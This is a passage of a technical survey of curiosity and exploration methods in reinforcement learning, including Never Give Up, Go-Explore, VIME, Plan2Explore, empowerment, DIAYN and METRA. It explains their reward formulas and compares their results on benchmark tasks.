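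More recent work has tried to make RND's bonus behave like a count again. A fixed random target may be harder to predict for some states than for others, so two states with the same number of visits can earn different bonuses. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) replaces the fixed target with a fresh draw on each visit from a normal distribution for that state. In the ideal case, the predictor learns the average of the draws from all $n$ visits. The expected squared error of that average is $\sigma^2/n$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the distribution, so the error shrinks at a known rate as visits increase. The analysis assumes that the distributions for different states are independent, which the paper acknowledges may not hold because neural networks tend to give similar states similar outputs.

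### Novelty that returns in every episode

If visit counts never go down, an agent that has entered the first room a thousand times earns almost nothing there, even if the only route to an unexplored room leads through it. If the agent has also forgotten the route, nothing encourages it to relearn it. DeepMind's Never Give Up therefore gives the agent an episodic memory, which is empty at the start of every episode.

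The agent uses an encoder trained like ICM's, by guessing which action came between two observations. At each step it compares the features of the current observation, $f(x_t)$, with the ten most similar entries $f_i$ in memory:

$$r_t^{\text{episodic}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\sum_i K\big(f(x_t), f_i\big)} + c}, \qquad K = \frac{\epsilon}{d^2/d_m^2 + \epsilon}$$

Here $d$ is the distance between the two sets of features, $d_m^2$ is a running average of such squared distances, and $c$ and $\epsilon$ are both 0.001. An exact match adds 1 to the sum, while a memory at a typical distance adds only about 0.001. The sum is therefore a rough count of visits within the episode, and the reward is again one over its square root.

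The agent then multiplies this reward by a factor between 1 and 5, which is larger when RND's error is unusually high. Since the factor never falls below 1, the agent earns a bonus again in the next episode even for a room it has known for billions of frames.

In the maze with changing colours, the agent followed each branch as far as it could and then went back to try another. Recording the colours would not have helped the agent's encoder during training, just as recording the leaves would not have helped ICM's.

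A bonus that never disappears can distort what the agent finally learns to do. In *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025) argue that a good exploration bonus should fade to zero once the agent has learned how its surroundings work, and they prove that bonuses based on information gain do so. Never Give Up instead trains 32 policies in one network, each with its own weight on the intrinsic reward, from 0 to 0.3. The policy with weight 0 is trained to maximize only the game score, and the researchers use that one for evaluation. This answers much of the objection but requires a lot of training, in this case 35 billion frames, or more than 18 years of play.

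Never Give Up averaged about 10,400 points in Montezuma's Revenge. A simpler agent with a similar learning algorithm and RND as its only bonus scored about the same, which suggests that the episodic memory contributed little there. The memory made a much larger difference in Pitfall!, where Never Give Up averaged 8,400 points and the agent with only RND scored about zero. No previous agent had achieved a positive score in that game without demonstrations or other special help.

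A version with a single policy and no RND scored even higher in Pitfall!, at 15,200. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues offer several possible reasons. One is that the game shows a timer, so the image keeps changing even when the agent stays in the same room. Another is that many rooms look alike, so RND gives little reward for finding a new one.

The team's next agent was Agent57, which Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020), in *Agent57*, describe as the first to beat the human benchmark on all 57 games in the standard Atari set. It differs from Never Give Up mainly in two ways:

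- **It estimates the two kinds of reward with separate networks.** The researchers show why with a coin in an empty room. Taking the coin earns a point and ends the episode, so the task policy should go straight to it, while the most curious policy should avoid it and visit every other square. A single network had trouble learning both.
- **It chooses how curious to be.** Before each episode, a simple algorithm picks one of the 32 policies, favouring those that have recently scored well. In some games it began with exploratory policies and later moved to ones that concentrated on the score.

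Agent57 averaged 9,352 points in Montezuma's Revenge, slightly less than its predecessor. It trained for 90 billion frames. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) presents a more efficient successor, MEME. In Alien, MEME scored about 41,000 after 200 million frames, while Agent57 scored only about 3,100 after a billion.

### Going back before exploring

*First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020) attributes the limits of earlier methods to two problems it calls detachment and derailment.

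Detachment happens when an agent has used up the bonus that would lead it back to unexplored space. For example, an agent at a junction between two long corridors might explore part of the left one before the episode ends, then happen to go right in the next episode. By the time it finishes with the right corridor, there is no bonus left near the entrance to the left one to lead it to the unexplored space further along. Derailment happens when the agent does head for a promising place but keeps trying random actions on the way, one of which sends it off course or kills it.

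Their algorithm, Go-Explore, keeps an archive of the places it has reached and repeats four steps:

1. It picks a place from the archive, usually one it has seldom visited.
2. It returns to that place without exploring on the way.
3. It explores from there, in the simplest version by taking 100 mostly random actions.
4. It adds any new places to the archive, and replaces a stored route if it has found a better one.

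In Go-Explore, a "place" is a cell, meaning a group of similar images. The algorithm forms cells by shrinking each image and reducing its shades of grey until similar images become identical. It still uses visit counts, but to choose where exploration starts rather than as a reward. The chance of picking a cell is proportional to $1/\sqrt{C+1}$, where $C$ is the number of exploration steps that have visited it.

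The simplest way to return is to restore a saved state, as a player might load a saved game. This method produces a fixed list of actions, which would fail if the game behaved slightly differently. A second stage therefore trains a neural network on the best lists, with sticky actions switched on. The resulting policy averaged 43,791 points in Montezuma's Revenge, about four times the best earlier result under the same test conditions.

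The team then defined the cells by hand, using the room, the character's position, the level and the keys it held. The average score rose to 1,731,645, above the human world record of 1.2 million. *Go-Explore* (2019) describes an earlier version that averaged 666,474 with this kind of help.

Robots and people can't return to a saved state in the real world, so Ecoffet and colleagues also trained a policy to get back to the chosen cell by playing normally. This policy averaged 97,728 points with hand-designed cells. All three of their 2020 scores therefore depend on saved states, hand-designed cells or both.

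| Method | Average score | Training frames | Special help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-counts (2016) | 6,600 (one run) | 100 million | None |
| RND (2018) | 8,152 | 2 billion | None |
| Never Give Up (2020) | 10,400 | 35 billion | None |
| Agent57 (2020) | 9,352 | 90 billion | None |
| Go-Explore, image cells (2020) | 43,791 | 30 billion | Saved states |
| Go-Explore, hand-designed cells (2020) | 1,731,645 | 20 billion | Saved states and knowledge of the game |

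Small differences in this table mean little because the scores were not all measured the same way. The final tests of RND and Go-Explore used sticky actions, while those of Never Give Up and Agent57 did not. Agent57's figure is also its best average at any point in training.

Ecoffet and colleagues used a simulated robot arm to compare returning to a place more closely with being rewarded for novelty. The arm had to put an object on a particular shelf, and two of the four shelves were behind latched doors. The researchers gave a standard learning algorithm a bonus of $1/\sqrt{n}$ for the same cells that Go-Explore used. The algorithm never learned to grasp the object reliably and earned no task reward in 2 billion frames. Go-Explore found successful sequences for all four shelves within 20 million frames, and 198 of its 200 runs ended with a reliable policy.

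Both methods defined novelty the same way, so the definition cannot explain the gap. But only Go-Explore could restore saved states, so the experiment doesn't show how much of its advantage came from remembering promising places and how much from jumping straight back to them.

### Spreading visits evenly

A designer can also reward an agent for spreading its time evenly over all states. Let $d(s)$ be the share of its time that the agent spends in state $s$. The state entropy is

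$$H(d) = -\sum_s d(s)\log_2 d(s)$$

Suppose there are four rooms. An agent that spends 97% of its time in one room and 1% in each of the others has a state entropy of 0.24 bits. If it spends a quarter of its time in each, the entropy is 2 bits, the highest possible value. To push the agent toward spending equal time in each room, the designer can give it a reward of $-\log_2 d(s)$ for being in state $s$, where $d(s)$ is the fraction of its time it spends there. In the first case, the reward is 0.04 in the usual room and 6.64 in any of the others. The average of this reward over the agent's time equals the state entropy.

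A count bonus shrinks everywhere as training goes on, but this reward depends only on the proportion of visits each place gets. If the agent starts to neglect a room, the reward there rises again, which gives the agent a reason to go back.

With images, $d(s)$ is unknown for the same reason that a table of counts fails. A common substitute is the distance from the current observation to its nearest neighbours among earlier ones, since an observation far from all the others must be in a rarely visited region. Never Give Up does something similar within an episode. C-TeC's contrastive reward is also related to entropy, but to the entropy of the agent's future states.

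State entropy gives every state equal value, useful or not. If a television can show a thousand distinguishable patterns of static, they count as a thousand states, and an agent trained to spread its visits evenly should see them all. The results therefore depend heavily on which observations count as different states.

Go-Explore's scores suggest how much this choice can matter. Both versions in the table used saved states and the same kind of second stage, but the one with hand-designed cells scored about 40 times as much. Part of the gain came from better rules for choosing cells, which the hand-designed cells made possible. People had built in the knowledge that keys and rooms matter and that the position of a skull does not. An encoder like the one in Never Give Up can learn some of this, because it tends to leave out what the agent doesn't control. But an agent also controls many things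 that don't help it progress, such as how often it jumps over a skull.

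## Rewarding what is learned

Suppose an agent can press a light switch it already understands, push a ball whose motion it is learning to predict, or watch static on a television. It tries each activity 200 times and compares its average prediction error in the first 100 attempts with that in the next 100.

| Activity | Earlier error | Later error | Reward for prediction error | Reward for learning progress |
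|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light switch (mastered) | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Ball (learnable) | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Static (random) | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |

An agent rewarded for prediction error chooses the static, as in the noisy TV problem, while an agent rewarded for learning progress, the rate at which its errors fall, chooses the ball. Once it can predict the ball as well as it predicts the switch, the reward for the ball also drops to zero and the agent moves on.

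Learning is harder to measure than error. Some researchers measure how much each observation changes the agent's beliefs, and others compare the agent's errors over time.

### Information gain

Information gain is the amount by which an observation changes the agent's beliefs about how the world works. Let $\theta$ stand for one possible way the world might work, and $h$ for everything the agent has seen so far. The agent's prior belief is $p(\theta \mid h)$. After it takes action $a$ and observes $s'$, it has a posterior belief, $p(\theta \mid h, a, s')$. The information gain is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between them:

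$$\text{IG} = \sum_\theta p(\theta \mid h, a, s')\,\log_2 \frac{p(\theta \mid h, a, s')}{p(\theta \mid h)}$$

Suppose a good switch lights a lamp 90% of the time and a faulty one only 10% of the time. The agent thinks its switch is equally likely to be either. It presses the switch and the lamp lights, so the probability that the switch is good rises from 0.5 to 0.9. The information gain is $0.9\log_2(0.9/0.5) + 0.1\log_2(0.1/0.5)$, or about 0.53 bits.

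The agent's surprise was 1 bit because it had given the lamp a 50% chance of lighting. The other 0.47 bits come from the randomness of the switch, which learning cannot remove. After many presses the agent knows which switch it has, so its information gain is almost zero, but its average surprise is still 0.47 bits.

This sum is easy with two possible switches, but a neural network's weights have far too many possible settings to go through. Houthooft, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *VIME*, approximate it by replacing each weight with a bell curve. The mean $\mu$ is the current estimate of the weight, and the standard deviation $\sigma$ shows how uncertain the estimate is. If an observation moves the mean to $\mu'$ and leaves $\sigma$ unchanged, the information gain for that weight, using natural logarithms, is

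$$\frac{(\mu' - \mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

A shift of 0.1 adds 0.02 to the reward if $\sigma$ is 0.5, but 0.5 if $\sigma$ is 0.1. The agent therefore earns more for changing a belief it was fairly sure of. For each transition, VIME does the following:

1. It estimates how this one transition would change all the bell curves, using a single approximate update instead of full training.
2. It adds up the information gain over all the weights.
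3. It divides the total by a typical value from recent trajectories.
4. It multiplies the result by a constant and adds it to the extrinsic reward.

Information gain fades, but the division keeps the bonus for a typical transition from fading with it. Houthooft and colleagues expect the differences in bonus between transitions to disappear once the model has learned everything, which would leave the agent no reason to prefer one transition to another.

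Researchers tested VIME on three simulated tasks with sparse rewards: driving a car out of a valley, swinging a pole upright and making a two-legged "cheetah" run forward. Agents that explored by adding random noise to their actions almost never reached the goal, and agents rewarded for prediction error also did badly. Agents using VIME reached the goal in most runs. In a harder task, a robot had to swim around collecting apples and avoiding bombs. It earned no reward until it could swim, but with VIME it learned coordinated movements anyway.

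However, simple counting can do about as well. *Comprehensive Overview of Reward Engineering and Shaping in Advancing Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2024) describes a comparison of VIME with Tang and colleagues' method of counting short codes. VIME did better on the cheetah task, the two were about equal on the car task, and counting did better on the swimmer task. None of these tasks contains anything like a noisy television, so they don't test the main reason for preferring information gain.

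VIME's networks were also tiny. The largest had two layers of 64 units, and the observations were at most 33 numbers rather than images. Treating every weight as independent makes the calculation practical, but it only roughly approximates what a network has learned, because the effect of each weight depends on the others. Larger networks require more computation and make the approximation worse.

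### A robot that learns commands

One way to avoid these drawbacks is to measure changes in beliefs about the present situation rather than about the network's weights. Tinker, Doya and Tani (2026) did this at the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology in *Curiosity-driven development of action and language in robots through self-exploration*.

Their simulated robot has two wheels, an arm, touch sensors and a camera with 16 × 16 pixels. It hears commands such as "push left blue dumbbell". Six verbs, six colours and five shapes make 180 possible commands. The researchers trained the robot on 60 of them and tested it on the other 120. A second voice names any goal the robot achieves, even if it was not the one commanded.

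For each of its senses $i$, the robot's world model contains a hidden state $z_i$, which summarises what it believes is going on. It has a belief $p(z_i)$ before the latest observation and an updated belief $q(z_i)$ afterwards. The curiosity reward is the weighted sum of the changes:

$$r^{\text{int}} = \sum_i \eta_i \, D_{\text{KL}}\big[q(z_i)\,\|\,p(z_i)\big]$$

Tinker and colleagues' 2025 preprint lists the weights $\eta_i$ as 0.03 for vision, 1 for touch, 1 for the arm's position and movement, and 0.3 for the feedback voice. The robot also received an extrinsic reward for carrying out the command and a small bonus for varied movements.

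This reward differs from information gain as defined above. If the robot had a television with a remote control, it would be rewarded for each new channel because its belief about what was on the screen would change, even if it already knew exactly how the television worked. Training only partly discourages this, because the world model learns to keep the same KL term small but must also represent the current channel to predict the next image.

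The researchers compared three groups of ten robots. One group had no curiosity reward, one was curious about everything except the feedback voice, and one was curious about the voice as well. In each training epoch, a robot attempted one command for up to 30 steps, then learned from a batch of stored attempts. After 60,000 epochs, the fully curious robots carried out 85.1% of the commands they had not been trained on. The robots without curiosity carried out 41% at that point and 80.8% after 120,000 epochs. Curiosity therefore roughly halved the training time, but the robots could learn without it.

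Performance rose with each level of curiosity. I suspect the feedback voice was especially useful because it speaks only when the robot has achieved one of the goals. Curiosity about the voice therefore rewards the robot for the named actions it will later have to perform on command.

OIST's figures fit this explanation. *Success rate of robots with and without curiosity* (2026) reports the largest gains for complex tasks such as pushing, which a robot rarely completes by accident.

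Tinker and colleagues also tested a standard reinforcement learning system with a memory but no world model. It scored almost 0% on untrained commands when it had to learn all six verbs, and about 59% when it had to learn only three. This is little evidence about the effect of curiosity, because the system also differs from the curious robots in other ways. The robots with the same world model but no curiosity reward are a better comparison.

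Halfway through training, the curious robots often knocked objects over, although no command required it. In OIST's *Curious robots mimic how children can learn to understand language*, Tinker compares this to play and credits the robots with "what appears to be a genuine understanding of language." That is generous for a system that connects three-word commands with six kinds of action. Curiosity also didn't make up for a small vocabulary. With only 48 possible commands, the curious robots' success on untrained ones fell to 29%.

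### Disagreement among several models

Another way to estimate what an agent doesn't know is to train several ordinary networks and compare their predictions. Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019), in *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, used five forward models. Each started from different random weights and trained on a different random sample of the agent's experience. The intrinsic reward is the variance of their predictions:

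$$r^{\text{int}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big\|f_k(s,a) - \bar f(s,a)\big\|^2$$

Here $f_k$ is the prediction of model $k$, $\bar f$ is the average prediction, and $K$ is 5. Suppose the models predict 0.1, 0.4, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9 for an action the agent has never tried. The average is 0.5 and the reward is 0.076. Now suppose the outcome is a coin flip, recorded as 0 or 1. With enough data every model predicts 0.5, so the reward is zero, although the squared prediction error stays at 0.25.

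The models need time to reach this agreement. If each one estimated the average from its own $n$ coin flips, the variance between their estimates would be about $0.25/n$, or 0.025 after 10 flips and 0.0025 after 100. Noise can therefore attract the agent at first, but not indefinitely.

Pathak and colleagues tested this with handwritten digits. A 0 always led to another 0, while a 1 led to a random digit from 2 to 9. The prediction-error reward stayed higher for the 1s, but disagreement fell almost to zero for both. Disagreement also did better than prediction error in Burda and colleagues' maze with a television and in Atari games with sticky actions. In ordinary Atari games, which have little randomness, it did about as well as earlier methods.

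The formula does not contain the observation that follows the action, so the agent can calculate the reward before it acts and adjust its policy directly to increase the disagreement. The researchers tested this on a real robot arm with three objects in front of it. After 700 interactions, the arm touched objects it had never seen before in 67% of its actions, compared with 17% for a random policy and only 1% for a policy trained on prediction error. But the prediction-error policy used an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, so the experiment does not show how much of the gap came from the reward and how much from the more efficient way of learning.

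Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues (2020), in *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models*, extended this idea to longer plans. They point out that most curious agents receive their reward only after reaching a new place, by which time it is less new. Their agent, Plan2Explore, instead looks for places where it *expects* its models to disagree. It repeats four steps:

1. It trains a world model on everything it has seen.
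2. It trains five small networks to predict the features of the next image.
3. It imagines sequences of actions inside the world model, and trains an exploration policy to reach situations where the five predictions differ.
4. It carries out that policy in the real environment and adds the results to its data.

Sekar and colleagues also explain why disagreement approximates information gain. The expected information gain equals the total uncertainty about the next observation minus the part that would remain if the agent knew the right model:

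$$I(s';\theta \mid s,a) = H(s' \mid s,a) - H(s' \mid \theta,s,a)$$

If every network assumes the same fixed amount of noise, the second term is constant. The agent can then increase its expected information gain only by finding actions for which the networks' predictions differ more.

The team tested Plan2Explore on 20 simulated control tasks. The agent saw only camera images and explored without any task reward. The team then supplied a reward function, and the agent learned the task entirely inside its world model. It performed nearly as well as Dreamer, a similar agent that had received task rewards throughout, and beat it at making a one-legged robot hop.

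The benefits of exploring without a task were clearest with the simulated cheetah. Dreamer practised only running forward, and the data it collected were almost useless for running backward or doing flips. Plan2Explore's data worked for all four tasks. A version of Plan2Explore that did not plan ahead to new places did worse, so the planning contributed as well as the disagreement.

Both methods assume that the networks will disagree about anything they have not learned. This usually seems to hold, but is not guaranteed. Networks with the same design and similar data can make the same mistake, and the agent then gets no reward where it still has a lot to learn. Pathak and colleagues give the example of a robot arm handling a bunch of keys, which move in ways that are very hard to predict but not random. If all five networks predict the same average outcome, the agent is no longer rewarded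 for handling the keys, even though a better network could have learned more.

### Learning progress and the robot playground

Schmidhuber's theory measures learning by its results. In his later versions, the agent tries to store its history in as few bits as possible, and its reward is the number of bits it saves when its model improves:

$$r^{\text{int}} = C(\text{history};\text{old model}) - C(\text{history};\text{new model})$$

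Here $C$ is the length of the compressed history. Suppose an agent has recorded a thousand digits that alternate between 0 and 1. Without a rule, it needs 1,000 bits to store them. If it discovers the rule and can then store them in 20 bits, it receives a reward of 980, but only once. A thousand coin flips have no such rule, so the agent receives no reward for them.

Houthooft and colleagues showed that the compression reward is closely related to information gain. If the agent updates its beliefs exactly by Bayes' rule, the compression reward equals the KL divergence used for information gain, with the prior and posterior swapped. The two rewards performed about equally well in their experiments.

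Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007) applied learning progress to a real robot in *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*. They put a Sony AIBO robot dog on a baby's play mat with toys it could bite or hit. Their algorithm, Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity, could not simply reward a fall in the robot's overall error, because turning from static to a blank wall would cut the error from 0.9 to 0.01 without the robot learning anything.

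The algorithm therefore divides the robot's experience into regions, each containing similar situations and actions. When a region has collected enough examples, the algorithm splits it in two, so that the outcomes within each part are as similar as possible. Each region $R$ has its own predictor and its own record of errors. Its learning progress is the average error in an earlier window of time minus the average in the latest window:

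$$LP_R(t) = \bar e_R(t-\tau) - \bar e_R(t)$$

If the earlier errors in a region were 0.8, 0.7 and 0.75 and the latest are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.55, the progress is 0.2. The robot usually chooses an action from the region where it expects the most progress.

The robot began with a disorganised mixture of movements. It then concentrated on one kind of action at a time, later directed its actions towards the toys, and finally learned which toys it could bite and which it could hit. Oudeyer, Kaplan and colleagues stress in *The Playground Experiment* that nobody had programmed this sequence. *Self-organization of early vocal development in infants and machines* describes the same general pattern, in which learning progress leads a system from easy skills to more complex ones.

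The robot still relied heavily on its designers. *Curiosity driven reinforcement learning for motion planning on humanoids* notes that it chose among pre-built behaviours and did not control its motors directly. It also acted at random 30% of the time. It considered only the reward for its next action, so it could not plan a dull series of steps towards something interesting.

Learning progress also takes many attempts to measure. Suppose individual errors in a region vary with a standard deviation of 0.3, and the average error is falling by 0.05 from one window to the next. Each window needs about 290 attempts for that fall to be twice its standard error. With shorter windows, random variation would often look like progress, while longer ones would keep rewarding the robot after it had stopped learning.

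### Measuring progress without retraining

To measure what one observation taught an agent that uses a modern neural network, we normally have to train the network on it and test the result, which takes too much computation to do at every step. In *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) ask whether in-context learning could replace this training. A large sequence model can learn from examples in its input without changing its weights, so we can measure what an observation contributed by hiding it from the input and checking how much worse the model's predictions become.

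Their main reward does this for every later observation in the trajectory:

$$r_t^{\text{sum}} = \sum_{t'>t}\Big[\log \rho(s_{t'} \mid \text{history}) - \log \rho(s_{t'} \mid \text{history without } s_t)\Big]$$

Here $\rho$ is the probability the model assigns to an observation. The theorems assume that the model predicts as well as an ideal Bayesian reasoner.

When outcomes are partly random and depend on the previous state, no reward calculated from a finite number of the model's predictions equals information gain in every environment. Suppose a robot knows everything about a slippery floor. Seeing where it has just slid still helps it predict where it will be next, so $r^{\text{sum}}$ rewards that observation even though the robot learns nothing about the floor from it. A longer trajectory does not remove this bias.

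The result is better when trials are independent, meaning each outcome depends only on the action and a fixed hidden rule. The average of $r^{\text{sum}}$ is then never more than the information gain, and approaches it as the trajectory gets longer. The team also studied a reward based on Schmidhuber's learning progress, which measures how much better the model would predict the *same* observation after learning from it. With independent trials, the model can estimate this by predicting what would happen if the agent repeated its action. The average of this reward is never less than the information gain.

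The two rewards differ for the first press of the lamp's switch, which had an information gain of 0.53 bits. If the agent presses the switch only once more, $r^{\text{sum}}$ for the first press averages 0.32 bits, and more presses bring it closer to 0.53. The other reward is $\log_2(0.82/0.5)$, or 0.71 bits, because the first press raises the agent's probability that the lamp will light from 0.5 to 0.82.

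Elmoznino and colleagues tested both learning rewards on estimating an unknown function, playing the code-breaking game Mastermind and discovering the rules of a simulated chemistry set. When part of the environment was noisy, agents trained on surprise did worse than agents acting at random, while both learning rewards worked well. Agents trained on surprise did very well in Mastermind without noise. But the trials in all three tasks are independent, so the experiments don't show how large the bias would be for a robot moving through a building.

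The method avoids retraining the model at every step, but the agent still has to wait for its reward, because $r^{\text{sum}}$ depends on the rest of the trajectory. The model's limited input length also restricts how long an agent can keep accumulating progress. A model trained on random actions may predict poorly once a curious policy starts to collect quite different data, and its errors would then distort the reward that guides the policy.

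## Rewarding control, and letting agents set their own goals

An agent rewarded for learning stops getting reward from a light switch once it can predict what the switch does. The switch is still useful because it lets the agent control whether the room is light or dark. An agent rewarded for control gets reward for what it can make happen, even when it has nothing left to learn about it.

### Empowerment

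Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv at the University of Hertfordshire introduced empowerment in 2005 as a measure of an agent's influence over its later observations. Suppose the agent is in state $s$, carries out a sequence of actions $A$ and then observes $S'$. Its empowerment is the maximum mutual information between the two:

$$E(s) = \max_{p(A)} I(A; S' \mid s) = \max_{p(A)} \big[H(S' \mid s) - H(S' \mid A, s)\big]$$

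Here $p(A)$ is the probability of choosing each sequence. The first entropy is large when many outcomes are possible. The second is the uncertainty that remains when we know the agent's actions, so subtracting it removes any variety that comes from chance.

In a simple example, an agent on a grid can move up, down, left or right, or wait. Moves always succeed, except that walking into a wall leaves the agent where it is. There are $5^3 = 125$ sequences of three actions, but from the middle of an open floor they lead to only 25 different cells. Nothing is random, so the second entropy is zero. The first is highest when the agent chooses its sequences so that all 25 cells are equally likely, which gives an empowerment of $\log_2 25$, or 4.64 bits. From a corner the agent can reach only 10 cells, so its empowerment there is $\log_2 10$, or 3.32 bits. An agent rewarded for empowerment will therefore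 leave the corner.

The maximum in the formula matters because an agent that acts at random ends up near its starting point more often than far from it. From the middle of the floor, random actions give a mutual information of only 4.25 bits.

Empowerment solves the original noisy TV problem. A television that jumps between 1,024 channels whatever the agent does adds nothing to the agent's empowerment. If a button triggers the random jump, the agent controls only whether the channel changes, which adds about 1 bit. But a remote control with a separate button for each channel adds 10 bits, so the agent may still end up in front of the television, because empowerment depends on how many outcomes the agent can choose between, regardless of whether any of them matter.

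An agent that can no longer act has an empowerment of zero, so rewarding empowerment also encourages caution, sometimes too much. Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu (2025), in *From Curiosity to Competence*, tested this on a grid with walls, deadly lava and ice on which the agent slipped at random. The only way out of the starting corner was a narrow gap beside the lava. An agent rewarded for empowerment one step ahead never died, but it also never left its starting state. An agent rewarded for information gain explored the most, but often slid into the lava. Adding the two rewards together produced more discoveries per death than either reward alone. The agent explored most of the grid and avoided the ice once it learned that it could not control its movements there.

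Empowerment probably failed when used alone because the agent calculated it from its own model of the grid. Before the agent has tried a cell, the model treats every outcome there as equally likely whatever the agent does, so the cell appears to offer no control. Information gain gives the agent a reason to try the cell and learn what its actions do there.

The calculation soon becomes impractical. With ten steps instead of three, the same five actions can form almost 10 million sequences, and the agent needs the probability of every outcome of each. If it sees through a camera, it must also work out which images show the same outcome, since two views of one place rarely match exactly. When Mantiuk and colleagues gave the task to an agent that learned a world model from images, they could not compute the best distribution of actions, so they assumed random actions instead. This agent explored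 its corner but did not get through the gap either.

### Skills that a classifier can recognise

Instead of considering every sequence of actions, an agent can learn a small set of behaviours and measure how much its choice among them determines where it goes. Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, did this with an algorithm called DIAYN, after the paper's title. Each behaviour, or skill, is the same policy with a different label $z$ as an extra input. Training repeats four steps:

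1. The algorithm picks a label at random at the start of an episode.
2. The policy acts on the current state and the label until the episode ends.
3. A classifier looks at each state and estimates the probability $q(z \mid s)$ of each label.
4. The policy learns to increase the reward below, while the classifier learns to guess better.

$$r^{\text{int}} = \log q(z \mid s) - \log p(z)$$

Suppose there are four equally likely labels, so $p(z)$ is 0.25. With base-2 logarithms, the reward is 0 if the classifier gives the right label a probability of 0.25, which is no better than chance, and 2 bits if it gives a probability of 1. If the probability is only 0.1, the reward is −1.32 bits. The policy therefore learns to visit states that reveal which label it received. The classifier and the policy are trained toward the same goal, unlike the forward model and policy in ICM.

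The average reward is a lower bound on the mutual information between skills and states, so DIAYN can be seen as increasing the empowerment of an agent whose "actions" are whole skills. However, it keeps all the skill labels equally likely instead of searching for the best distribution. An earlier method that learned the distribution chose the most varied skills more often. The others had little chance to improve, and the method ended up practising only a handful of skills.

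DIAYN also rewards each skill for acting as randomly as possible. A skill that acts randomly is recognisable only if it stays well away from the states that other skills visit, so this reward should push the skills apart. On a simple grid, the best solution divides the cells almost evenly among the skills.

Without any task reward, a simulated cheetah learned to run forwards and backwards at various speeds and to do flips. A four-legged "ant" learned to jump and to walk along many curved paths, though never in a straight line. The researchers then froze these skills and trained a second policy to choose among them. This let the cheetah learn to jump hurdles and the ant learn to visit five points in order. Both did better than with standard algorithms or VIME.

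Eysenbach and colleagues warned that skills can be distinguishable without being different in any way that matters. Suppose two skills both make a robot stand still, but one raises its left foot by a centimetre. If the classifier can detect this difference, it can identify the skill with certainty, and the robot gets the full reward of 1 bit. Two skills that made the robot walk to opposite ends of a field would earn no more. The bonus for random actions works against this but often isn't enough, and later researchers found that such methods tend to settle on simple or static behaviours.

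### Making skills go somewhere

*METRA* (Park, Rybkin and Levine, 2023) rewards an agent for learning skills that lead to states far apart from each other. It measures the distance between two states as the smallest number of time steps the agent needs to get from one to the other. This works with images, where pixel differences are a poor measure of how far a robot has walked.

METRA has an encoder $\phi$ that places each state on a kind of map, usually with two or four dimensions for a walking robot. Two states one step apart may be at most 1 unit apart on the map. Each skill $z$ is a direction, and the reward is how far the agent moves in that direction:

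$$r^{\text{int}} = \big(\phi(s_{t+1}) - \phi(s_t)\big)^\top z$$

If the skill is "east", or (1, 0), and a step takes the agent from (2, 3) to (2.6, 3.8), the reward is 0.6. Over an episode the intermediate positions cancel, so the total depends only on where the agent started and finished. A robot that raises and lowers its foot earns nothing overall. Because a single step can cover at most 1 unit on the map, a total of 100 requires a final state at least 100 steps from the first.

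The agent can use the same map to reach a goal without further training. It finds the goal's position on the map and follows the skill that points towards that position.

The Berkeley team compared METRA with 11 earlier methods on five simulated robots and tasks. METRA was the only one to learn varied ways of moving around for a four-legged robot and a humanoid that both saw only camera images. ICM, RND and Plan2Explore struggled even with the ant, which received numbers instead of images. An agent can keep finding new combinations of joint angles without going anywhere, because there are so many of them. METRA ignores most of these combinations because its small map has room only for the differences that take longest to cross. The researchers did help by colouring the floor so that the robots could tell from an image where they were.

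It is less clear why METRA works. In *Can a MISL Fly?*, Zheng, Tuyls and colleagues (2024) argued that researchers need not abandon mutual information. They showed that METRA's encoder approximately maximises a lower bound on mutual information, and that METRA's policy reward leaves out a term that discourages exploration. Their simpler method, CSF, keeps mutual information for the encoder and leaves the same term out of the reward. CSF performed about as well as METRA, but failed to discover skills when they put the term back. They also found that METRA enforces its one-unit limit only on average, so some steps are longer. These results are good evidence that the reward matters more than the theory of distances behind it, although both methods still reward movement across a learned map.

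Skills that cover a large area may not work elsewhere. In *Learning Generalizable Skill Policy with Data-Efficient Unsupervised RL*, Park, Oh and colleagues (2026) trained METRA with a robot that always started at the same point. When they moved the starting point, the same skill took the robot along a different path. The policy had learned to rely on the robot's absolute position, which it does not need for walking.

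Their method, GenDa, gives the policy a summary that leaves out what the map already records, such as location, and keeps the rest, such as limb position. It also updates the skill labels on stored episodes. METRA saves each episode with the label it used at the time, but the map keeps changing, so a label that meant "east" may later mean something else. GenDa replaces the old label with the direction of the whole episode on the current map.

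The researchers then trained a second policy to reach goals by choosing among the frozen skills. These are the success rates, averaged over four runs, for robots that received numbers instead of images:

| Robot and task | METRA | CSF | GenDa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid, usual start | 0.52 | 0.35 | 0.83 |
| Humanoid, random start | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.68 |
| Humanoid, hard maze | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
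| Four-legged robot, usual start | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| Four-legged robot, random start | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.35 |
| Dog, usual start | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.55 |

METRA did slightly better than GenDa with the four-legged robot at its usual start, but METRA's skills were almost useless from a random start. With camera images, GenDa's advantage was smaller. From a random start, the humanoid succeeded 30% of the time with GenDa and 16% with METRA.

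Rewarding distance strongly biases METRA toward fast movement, as Park, Cho and colleagues (2025) point out in *Periodic Skill Discovery*. Their alternative arranges states around a circle and rewards the agent for going round it at a set pace, so different circles produce gaits with different rhythms. GenDa's developers also say that favouring large movements makes it harder to learn the small, precise ones needed to handle objects.

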